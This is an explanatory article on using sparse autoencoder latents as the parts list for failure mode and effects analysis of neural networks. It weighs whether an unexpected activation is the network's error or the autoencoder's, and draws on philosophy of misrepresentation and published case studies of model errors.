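# Telling a model's failure from a sparse autoencoder's error

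## Failure-mode lists built from learned features

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a reliability engineering method that uses a worksheet to list a system's parts, how each part can fail, and the harm each failure would do. Applying FMEA to the inside of a neural network requires a list of parts, and the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are an obvious candidate. An SAE is a small second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit, or latent, has one such direction and a rule for when it activates. A person or a language model gives each latent a short label, usually based on the inputs that activate it most.

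Suppose an analyst has a latent labeled "cat", and it activates on a picture of a raccoon. If the network has confused the two animals, the error belongs in the failure-mode worksheet, and somebody may have to fix the network. But the network could be distinguishing cats from raccoons perfectly well while the SAE describes it badly. In that case, the worksheet would record an SAE error as a network failure.

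### What goes into the worksheet

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) divides the work into eight steps. The analyst first defines the system, including what each item is for, how well it should perform and what counts as its failure. The analyst then draws block diagrams showing which items depend on which, and next lists each item's failure modes, which are the ways a failure shows itself. Each mode gets a cause and up to three effects, on the item, on the next level up and on the whole system. In the later steps, the analyst grades the worst consequence on a four-class scale from minor to catastrophic, notes how an operator would detect the failure, and proposes a correction.

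The function of a smoke alarm's sensor, for example, is to send a signal when smoke passes a set density. One failure mode is a signal without smoke, which comes under "premature operation", the first entry in the Department's list of typical failure conditions. Dust in the chamber may be the cause. The local effect is a high sensor output, the effect one level up is that the siren sounds, and the end effect is that the household removes the battery. A latent that activates on an animal other than a cat looks like the same kind of failure, but the analogy holds only if the latent's function is to detect cats.

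Medical physicists, who have taken up FMEA widely, mostly rank failures by a single figure, the risk priority number (RPN). It is the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for occurrence (how often the failure happens), severity (how bad the result is) and detection (how likely the failure is to escape notice, with 10 the worst). Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through a clinic where a model helps physicians to read scans. They gave the failure mode "faulty model prediction" three causes:

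| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

In this list, the whole model is one component, and nothing inside it has its own row. Mercolli and colleagues offered the scores only as an illustration and doubted whether multiplying them means much. Their doubt seems reasonable because a fairly rare fault that nobody notices (3 × 8 × 10) gets the same score, 240, as a constant one that people usually catch (10 × 8 × 3).

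In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres score the same 63 failure modes. Even after discussion, the physicists disagreed more about detection than about severity or occurrence. The group also tried "action priority", a 2019 look-up table from the car industry that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. In their chosen scoring scenario, the table flagged seven failure modes. The traditional rule, which takes the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more, flagged those seven and 23 others.

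Detection would also be difficult to score in a worksheet built on latents, because the SAE both supplies the list of components and is used to detect when one malfunctions. An inaccurate SAE could therefore add failures that never happened and hide real ones.

All of these scores come after the first step, which is to define each item's function. The Department of Defense requires a statement of what counts as failure for each specified output, with allowable limits, and it recommends listing hardware item by item when drawings identify the items uniquely. Its procedure does not apply to software. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. Anyone with the network's file can list every neuron and connection, as an engineer can list hardware from a drawing. But training sets the connection strengths,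 and no engineer assigns the neurons their functions, so the list doesn't include them.

### Earlier attempts to look inside

Safety engineers ran into this blank column well before SAEs existed. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined a road-vehicle safety standard that calls for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They accepted that machine learning has its own types of fault, such as faults in the training set or the network's layout, but argued that any such fault can only raise the error rate. They concluded that there is only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and that most ordinary software fails in this way too.

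If engineers have specified only what a network should output, only its output can violate the specification. Even the output is hard to specify. Salay and colleagues asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and pointed out that a training set can't serve as one because it is necessarily incomplete. They also object to listing failure modes for a network's internal parts. An analyst may be able to interpret a trained network as a set of units with distinct functions, but that structure emerged in training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. A worksheet row about such a unit might no longer apply after the next update.

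Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed that certification should include "neuron-to-feature" traceability, which ties individual neurons to the conditions under which they activate. Their case study was a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres from 84 inputs, and they could only partly achieve this traceability. They had more success verifying a property of the output. For five networks trained on the same data, they used a solver to find the largest leftward speed each could suggest with a vehicle on the left, which ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. The proofs established this worst case but did not show which part of the network was responsible for it.

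*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that examines larger parts of a model. It adapts HAZOP, a relative of FMEA from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each element of a process to imagine how it might deviate. HILLS has three levels: the whole system, the model's development, and the model's interior. In the interior, the elements are single layers if the model has five or fewer, and blocks of layers if it has more. Applied to an underwater vehicle's object detector, HILLS produced rows such as one in which the element is feature extraction, the deviation is "wrong extracting", the cause is an unsuitable kernel size (the width of the patch that a filter covers), and the result is "wrong outputs". This row could help a developer choose settings. But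 as a failure mode, "wrong extracting" hardly differs from the single one that Salay and colleagues allowed, because a whole block's function is so broad that little can be said about how it fails except that the output is wrong.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines failure modes as "insufficiencies" of the trained model as a whole, which certain inputs expose. Its requirements are bounds on the model's behaviour, since a complete list of correct outputs is out of reach for all but the most trivial applications. This approach is workable, but it does not locate failures inside the network.

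### Why latents looked like better parts

A layer is too coarse to have one function, and even a single neuron has several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) begin by noting that the first step in understanding a network is to identify the correct components, and that neurons are poor ones. A neuron in a well-known image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

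One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. A feature here is something the network itself represents and uses. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along these directions seldom interfere with each other if few are present at once. The network's natural parts would then be directions, and an SAE is a way of searching for them.

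Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues used a small calculation to show that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word exactly but has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. A unit that responds to two unrelated things may therefore lower the training loss, and its mixed response alone is not enough reason to list it as a defect.

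Latents were attractive as parts because they seemed to come with functions. Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and set three criteria for a good decomposition: people can interpret when each latent is active, they can interpret what it does downstream, and the latents together account for much of what the layer does. Meeting the first two would fill in the missing "function" column, and meeting the third would give a complete parts list. Many of the latents did look far more coherent than neurons. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This question is easy to overlook because much of the literature calls the latents themselves "features".

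### How an SAE rewrites one activation

For each token (a word or a piece of one), a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, the activation $x$. The SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length 1, $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for it, $b_i$ and $b$ are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

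$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared length of the residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses. The second is a penalty on latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero. Neither term measures what the network does with $x$ afterwards or whether a latent makes sense to anyone.

A toy example in three dimensions shows the effect the sparsity penalty can have. Let the activation for the raccoon be $x = (2, 2, 1)$, and let the dictionary have four latents. The encoder projects $x$ onto each latent's direction and subtracts 0.5, and the decoder bias $b$ is zero.

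| Label | Direction | Projection of x | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| ringed tail | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| night | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| car | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.3 times the "cat" direction plus 0.5 times the "night" direction, or (1.38, 1.84, 0.5). The residual is (0.62, 0.16, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.66. An analyst who reads only the latents would conclude that the activation represents a cat at night. But the activation also contained 0.4 of "ringed tail", which distinguishes a raccoon from a cat. A later layer can still use that feature because it receives $x$ itself.

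The SAE is working as designed when it leaves out the tail, because doing so minimizes its loss. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.66 for the error plus 2.8 for the activity, or 3.46 in all, which is the lowest possible with this dictionary. A perfect reconstruction would need activations of 2.8, 0.4 and 1.0, so its loss would be 4.2 even with zero error. The activity penalty also lowers "cat" from 2.8 to 2.3, an effect called shrinkage. Newer designs avoid shrinkage. For example, a top-k SAE has no activity penalty and keeps only the k most active latents. With k = 2, "cat" and "night" return to full strength and the squared error falls to 0.16, but the tail is still missing.

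Two figures usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token (the count for the raccoon is 2). The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations, and explained variance is one minus the FVU. In the toy case, an average squared error of 0.66 and a variance of 9 would give an FVU of about 0.07. Definitions differ slightly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) uses the variance of the residual instead of its mean square, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. The two definitions agree when the residual averages zero.

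In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. About 65% of them never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, so a worksheet with one row per latent would have had about 22 million rows for latents with no observed activation.

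Neither figure shows whether the latents match the network's features. FVU also doesn't measure how the missing part affects the network's later computation. *SAEBench* (2025) tests this with its loss recovered score, which replaces the activation with the reconstruction and measures how well the network still predicts the next token. The same benchmark treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a more troubling result from a toy model whose true features were known. When the SAE had to use fewer latents per token than there were features present, the trained dictionary reconstructed the activations better than the correct one did, so choosing between them on error alone would have selected the wrong dictionary.

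### Five explanations for the raccoon

The analyst's observation, that the "cat" latent is active and the animal is a raccoon, has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The latent follows a real feature for small furry animals, and "cat" was a hasty name for it | The description |
| The latent does not match a feature | The network keeps the two animals apart, and the SAE has merged them or dropped what separates them | The SAE |
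| The network's feature is wrong but harmless | This layer lumps the animals together, and later layers sort them out | The network, with no effect on the output |
| The network's feature is wrong and causes a bad output | The network goes on to call the raccoon a cat | The network |
| The analyst's ground truth is wrong | There is a cat behind the raccoon, or the animal is a cat that somebody misfiled | The test data |

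Templeton and colleagues met the same difficulty with latents they had picked for being easy to interpret. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded strongly to mentions of the bridge and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations of each latent against its label, and strong activations fitted well but weak ones less so. The reasons they suggested fall into different categories of the table. Weak activation might represent low confidence in the network, the latent might cover related ideas, or the label might be slightly off. Dictionary learning might also have separated the features imperfectly, or features that are not quite perpendicular might interfere inside the network itself.

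Interference is easy to mistake for an SAE error. If the network's directions for "cat" and "raccoon" have a cosine of 0.3, a raccoon at strength 3 puts 0.9 along the "cat" direction, and an SAE that had learned both directions exactly could still report some "cat" activation. Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the 0.9. Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about weak activations, since the largest ones influence behaviour most. That is reasonable for judging a label, but it helps less with a safety worksheet, where a rare and weak response may deserve a row if its consequence is bad enough.

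The third and fourth explanations can look identical at the latent. They differ in severity score, which an analyst can set only by tracing the effect to the output. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A latent can be both carelessly labeled and badly matched in a network that does mistake raccoons for cats, and correcting the label would not fix the misclassification. FMEA is poorly suited to such cases. The Department of Defense procedure has the analyst treat each failure as the only one in the system, and consider a second failure when the first is undetectable. It has no column for a defect in the tool that produced the parts list, which here is the sparse autoencoder.

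## A detector that fires on the wrong animal

The raccoon example assumes that a network can be wrong about an animal, and philosophers have had trouble explaining what would make that true. In one of their standard cases, someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night. Similarly, an image network could contain a unit that activates on every horse and also on cows photographed in the dark. A person would call the activation on a cow an error, but that person already thinks of the unit as a horse detector. For the network itself to be wrong, something has to make the unit a horse detector that sometimes misfires rather than a "horse or cow at night" detector that works.

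### Why correlation cannot settle it

Suppose an analyst tests the unit on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. The unit activates only on the horses and the night cows. It has raised 20 false alarms if we describe it as a horse detector, and none if we describe it as a detector of horses or cows at night. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, is higher for the second description, at 0.53 bits compared with 0.39 for "horse" alone. An analyst who always picks the best-fitting description will never find an error, because they can expand the description to cover each apparent error.

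Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Fodor was criticizing the idea that a mental state is about whatever causes it. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes a cat is present. If her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that type, then it is about cats or small foxes, and her mistaken belief counts as true.

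One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor objected that the state might then mean "horse in good light", and that even if it means "horse" by day, the repair doesn't explain why it should mean the same after dark. An analyst who labels a latent from clear photographs and then applies the label to murky ones is relying on this repair.

The "cat" latent that activates on a raccoon raises the same problem, because its label also rests on correlation. The analyst could rename the latent "cat or raccoon", and the worksheet would no longer show a failure even though the network hadn't changed. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, Wentworth and Petersen (2025) describe the opposite danger, that a network's true horse representation might look polysemantic,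 like the neurons that respond to cats and cars, only because it is sometimes wrong.

### What the unit is for

Many philosophers hold that a thing can go wrong only if it has a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On Ruth Millikan's account, pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestral creatures survive, while the noise is a by-product. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning.

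Fred Dretske applied this idea to representation. Smoke indicates fire only where there is a fire, so indication by itself leaves no room for error. Dretske defines a representation as a state whose function is to indicate something, and a state can fail at its function. Either evolution or learning can give a state its function. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises Dretske, conditioning links an internal state to a movement because the state indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes the state's function. Training a network looks similar. If a unit tends to be active when a horse is present, training can strengthen its connection to the output "horse" for that reason. Wentworth and Petersen conclude that a researcher has to ask what training optimised an activation for, as well as when it occurs. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right solution, only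 evidence that one is possible.

Millikan also separated the producer of a signal from its consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. In a network, later layers are the consumers. If a network that cleans up noisy pictures receives a dark picture of a cow and fills in a horse, its later layers have treated the activation as a sign of a horse.

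But selection history may not pick out a single function. Frogs snap at small black dots, and in a frog's surroundings the dots are mostly flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes on causal theories, evolution could have selected the frog's visual system for locating flies or for locating black dots, since either would have fed the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as a leading reason for thinking the whole project might fail. Similarly, if every horse-shaped outline in a training set belongs to a horse, training could have selected a detector for horses or for horse-shaped outlines. One commenter on the dialogue noted that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing ever selected against responding to one. The commenter suggested instead calling the response a malfunction if later experience would eliminate it.

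Another commenter doubted that training puts pressure on any single part. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units for odd mixtures, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. For example, one unit might respond to horses and to cows at night, and another to all cows. A later layer can pick out exactly the horses by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's, and neither unit has made a mistake. I think this is the more serious objection for a parts list, because training adjusts every connection to reduce the whole network's loss and has no separate target for each unit.

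Petersen raised a complication with language models. They are trained to predict text, so a model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" is doing what it was trained to do, even though the sentence is false.

### Whether it leads to bad predictions

One commenter offers a rival answer that doesn't rely on functions. On this view, activating a horse unit in response to a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If an observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, the observer's state means "horse or cow at night". But an observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. The commenter objects to functions because people can be right or wrong about things that never mattered to their ancestors' survival, such as whether a light is a star or a comet.

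In the example of 1,000 photographs, the unit is active on 120, and 100 of those show horses. If later layers then give "horse" a probability of 5/6 and "cow" 1/6, their average loss on these 120 pictures is about 0.45, the lowest they can achieve using this unit alone. If they give "horse" 99%, the loss rises to about 0.78. An analyst can measure that difference without knowing the training history. But even the better-calibrated layers rate "horse" more likely than "cow" for every night cow, and a safety engineer may well count each one as a failure.

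The two answers often agree, because training usually penalises bad predictions. They differ on inputs unlike the training data. If training included no cows at night, selection history may not determine whether the unit's response to one is an error, but a confident prediction of a horse is still wrong.

Both answers add a standard that correlation lacks. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Use and usability*. They consider a brain region that responds to faces, and suppose that it responds identically to objects that merely look like faces. Going by information alone, the region represents "face or face-like object". If its task is to identify other people, its response to an electrical outlet is an error. But the scientist supplies that task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot settle disagreements about which task is right.

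### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' requirements into experimental tests of whether a network's activations represent some property of the input, relative to a stated task. The tests use probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples to read the property from the activations.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
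|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe reads the property correctly on new examples |
| Use | The network uses that information for the task | Reducing the information makes the output worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | An activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong | Correcting the information makes the output better in the expected way |

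It matters whether the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves the split to 50–50, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until probes read "noun", while keeping the readings of other properties roughly the same. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the researcher can keep this explanation. Any one probe may read the activation differently from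 later layers, so the change should hold across every plausible probe, and in practice the researcher has to train several. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a real experiment of this type, in which changing a model's encoding of subject-verb agreement improved the model's accuracy.

These tests apply to the raccoon case because the probes read the network's activations without the SAE. If shifting the activation towards "raccoon" changes a wrong answer to the right one, the network had misrepresented the animal at that layer. If the activations carry no information about the difference between cats and raccoons, Harding would say the layer fails to represent the difference rather than misrepresenting it.

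*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) accepts much of this but rejects the third criterion. Harding includes it on the grounds that misrepresentation helps explain failure, as representation helps explain success. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A driver who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour related to the feature, successful or not.

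The objection has some force against a general definition of representation, but less against using Harding's test in FMEA, which already judges parts against a stated purpose. In the map example, a bad map is harmless until the driver leaves the highway. An inaccurate part is likewise harmless until the network uses it, so its worksheet row has to state the conditions in which that will happen.

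### A faulty part in a working network

Another commenter on the dialogue, who had supervised research on SAE latents, suggested two explanations for the raccoon activation. It may be an artefact of the SAE's loss function, with the network's own cat detector unaffected. Researchers have measured similar mismatches in latents that seemed to track a word's first letter. Alternatively, the network's detector may respond to raccoons, and later layers correct the error. Training acts on the network as a whole, so the network can perform well even when one of its detectors is poor.

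The toy raccoon from the previous section can show both. Its activation measured 2.8 along the "cat" direction and 0.4 along "ringed tail". Suppose a later layer computes a cat score by taking the first number and subtracting eight times the second, and answers "cat" if the score is positive:

$$2.8 - 8 \times 0.4 = -0.4$$

The network correctly answers "not a cat", despite the strong "cat" signal. Suppose the analyst feeds the later layer the SAE's reconstruction instead. The reconstruction measures 2.3 along "cat" and 0 along "ringed tail", so the score is 2.3 and the answer becomes "cat", an error caused by the substitution.

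A fault that later layers correct may still deserve a row. If a bush hides the raccoon's tail, those layers subtract nothing, and the score is 2.8. The row would then describe the combination of a detector that responds to raccoons and a correction that depends on the tail being visible.

The fault can also lie in how a network uses an accurate detector. Baker and colleagues discuss people wearing prism glasses, who reach to one side of an object. Their visual system still carries good information about where the object is, but that information guides the hand incorrectly. Likewise, a network could encode a raccoon accurately and a later layer could use that information incorrectly, so repairing the detector wouldn't correct the error. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue more generally that what an internal state represents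 depends on its causes and effects within the algorithm that the system carries out. An analyst therefore can't determine a unit's function by looking at the unit alone.

### What the analyst has to specify

Suppose a carmaker and a stable use the same image network. The carmaker needs a unit that triggers braking for large animals, so activating on a cow at night is correct, whatever the unit's label. The stable needs to count its horses, so the same activation is a failure, though perhaps not a severe one. The worksheet therefore has to include the intended function, with the inputs and conditions it covers, before anyone can list a departure from it.

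It also has to state who or what sets that function. A developer can set it in a specification, or an analyst can try to infer it from training or from what later layers do with the activation. A latent's label is only a guess about function. The specified and inferred functions can conflict. If training never penalised confusing cows with horses at night, the unit may do everything training shaped it to do and still not meet the stable's specification. The row is then legitimate, but the cause is a gap in the training data, and the remedy is probably more pictures of cows at night.

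Finally, the analyst has to trace the downstream effect by changing the activation and observing later layers and the output. In the stable example, this means checking whether the night cow adds one to the count. If a later layer corrects the extra count, the analyst can record a local effect in the worksheet, along with the conditions under which the correction might fail, but should not record a miscount.

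## Two model errors traced through unexpected activations

Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce traced this error with Monitor, an interface that shows which of the model's neurons a prompt activates and groups neurons with similar labels. Some of the active groups had labels about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Both subjects could lead to this mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. When Transluce ablated neurons from these groups by setting them to zero, the model's accuracy on such comparisons rose by 21 percentage points.

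An analyst looking at the "cat" latent and the raccoon had to consider that the SAE might be describing the network badly. That can't be the explanation here, because neurons are part of the network, so their activations are exact and leave no residual.

### What the 21 points show

If the model treats decimals as verse numbers, its errors should follow a pattern. In verse order, the numbers run 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 9.12, and they form 65 pairs of unequal value (9.1 and 9.10 are equal). Verse order agrees with numerical order for 41 of these pairs, so a model that always used verse order would score 63%. Each of its 24 errors would involve one number with a single digit after the point and another with two, like 9.8 and 9.11. Ablating the responsible neurons should correct those 24 pairs and leave the other 41 unchanged, which is the kind of expected change that Harding's tests require.

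Overall accuracy is a less specific measure, because when a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer makes it right. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 21 points, since random answers move a score towards 50% and the model would have had to start at 29% or lower. But ablation could also make the model favour the shorter number. In the example, this would correct all 24 wrong answers and introduce only two errors, on 9.1 against 9.11 and 9.1 against 9.12. An analyst can rule this out by scoring pairs like those two separately. It also helps to ablate equally active neurons with unrelated labels and see whether accuracy rises as much.

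The labels need checking too. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce fine-tuned a language model to label all of the neurons, about 459,000, in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On automated metrics, the labels were about as good as a human expert's, but some are incomplete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in the same model that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its label doesn't mention John because it covers when the neuron activates and leaves out what the neuron adds to the output.

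The label "Bible verses" may also be too narrow. The neurons might respond to numbered sections in any document, or to software versions, where 9.11 also follows 9.8. In that case, the ablation would work just as well. The mention of the Bible would be wrong, but a worksheet could still record that the model orders decimals like section numbers.

A reader's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, describes a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's, and the interface showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the result is a good reason to run a larger test.

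### A familiar name and an invented answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin (a made-up name) plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly replies that it can't tell. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answers "basketball". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to a refusal that is on by default. When a user asks the assistant a question, this activates a group of units that they labelled "can't answer". Familiar people and things activate a different group, "known answer", which suppresses the "can't answer" units and lets the model answer.

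The model can invent an answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute errors like this to the name activating "known answer" units, which suppress the model's refusal even though it has no specific paper to offer.

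The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the units and letting the model answer again. When they activated "known answer" on the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" units also made it invent a sport. Both changes introduced an error where there was none, which shows that the mechanism can produce invented answers. Testing whether the misfire caused the invented title in the Karpathy case requires the opposite change. If it did, suppressing "known answer" should restore the refusal.

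Whether "misfire" is the right word depends on the units' function. If they exist to recognise familiar names, they worked correctly on Karpathy, and the fault lies in a refusal circuit that treats a familiar name as a sign that an answer is available. A developer would then make the refusal depend on something else. If the units exist to indicate that an answer is available, they were wrong, and a developer would retrain them to respond to fewer names. The effect in the worksheet is the same in both cases.

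These units are latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, rather than neurons. Both use a few latents at a time, but an SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with the transcoder and drew a graph of which latents influenced which. They added error terms to the graph for whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Even with these terms, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

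A graph of this kind could describe the replacement model better than it describes Claude. The interventions are stronger evidence because Lindsey and colleagues carried them out in the original model, so "chess" is Claude's own output. It is less certain that Claude uses "known answer" as a unit. The researchers grouped the latents by hand, and a direction from a learned dictionary might overlap several things the network keeps separate and still change the answer in the same way.

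### Latents suppressed in a robot's training

A robot can make a comparable mistake by closing its gripper on empty air, moving it across the table and opening it over a bowl. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A simulator tracks every object's position, so its record shows whether the robot was holding anything.

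Lee and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the models' activations for patches of the camera image. For each latent and each region of the scene, such as the gripper, they took the highest activation in each run. They averaged these peaks separately for three kinds of run: successes without hallucination, failures with hallucination, and other failures. The basic hallucination score was the average for hallucination failures minus the mean of the other two averages. A latent with averages of 6 in hallucination failures, 1 in successes and 3 in other failures would have a basic score of 6 − 2 = 4. Two further terms favoured latents that separated hallucinations from other failures and were weak in successes.

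They trained each model further, penalizing activation of the five top-scoring combinations of latent and region during hallucination failures and rewarding activation of five others associated with success. They kept the SAE fixed. For comparison, they tried gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the actions in its hallucination failures without using latents.

| Model | Version | Runs with a state hallucination | Successes without one |
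|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70% | 16% |
| OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Latents penalised and rewarded | 44% | 52% |
| π0.5 | Original | 40% | 39% |
| π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 60% | 4% |
| π0.5 | Latents penalised and rewarded | 23% | 52% |

The penalised latents also became less active, but that is weak evidence because the training was designed to reduce their activity. Lee and colleagues counted hallucinations from what the robot did, which is better evidence. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, failures with hallucination fell by 22 percentage points.

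The improvement from penalising the latents counts against the possibility that they were just representing the scene accurately. The camera shows a closed, empty gripper during a hallucination, so a latent that activates then might represent only what is visible. But penalising an accurate representation shouldn't help a robot grasp things.

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the latents. The average hallucination rate fell from 55% to 46% when they chose latents from activations pooled over the whole image, to 42% when they used individual patches, and to 34% when they used regions. The choice evidently mattered, but the main experiments include no run with latents picked at random, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training itself.

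The repair may also be shallow. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined language models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Robots may be different, but an engineer would want to test the repaired model on scenes unlike those in its extra training before closing the worksheet row.

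Many studies link latents to errors without intervening on the latents. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for latents behind factual errors in Gemma 2, Google's open language model. They scored each latent by how strongly its direction would favour the wrong word over the correct one if it went straight to the output, and kept the top 100 of 131,072. One latent they singled out was active on answers that wrongly gave the year 1993. A classifier trained on the 100 latents ranked a random false answer above a random true one 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen latents.

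Chen and colleagues call this causal detection, but they never changed a latent and reran the model. A latent's direct path to the output also leaves out what later layers do with it. The classifier could still be useful in FMEA by improving the detection score for false answers, since fewer would go unnoticed, but it would not fill in the cause column.

### When steering misses

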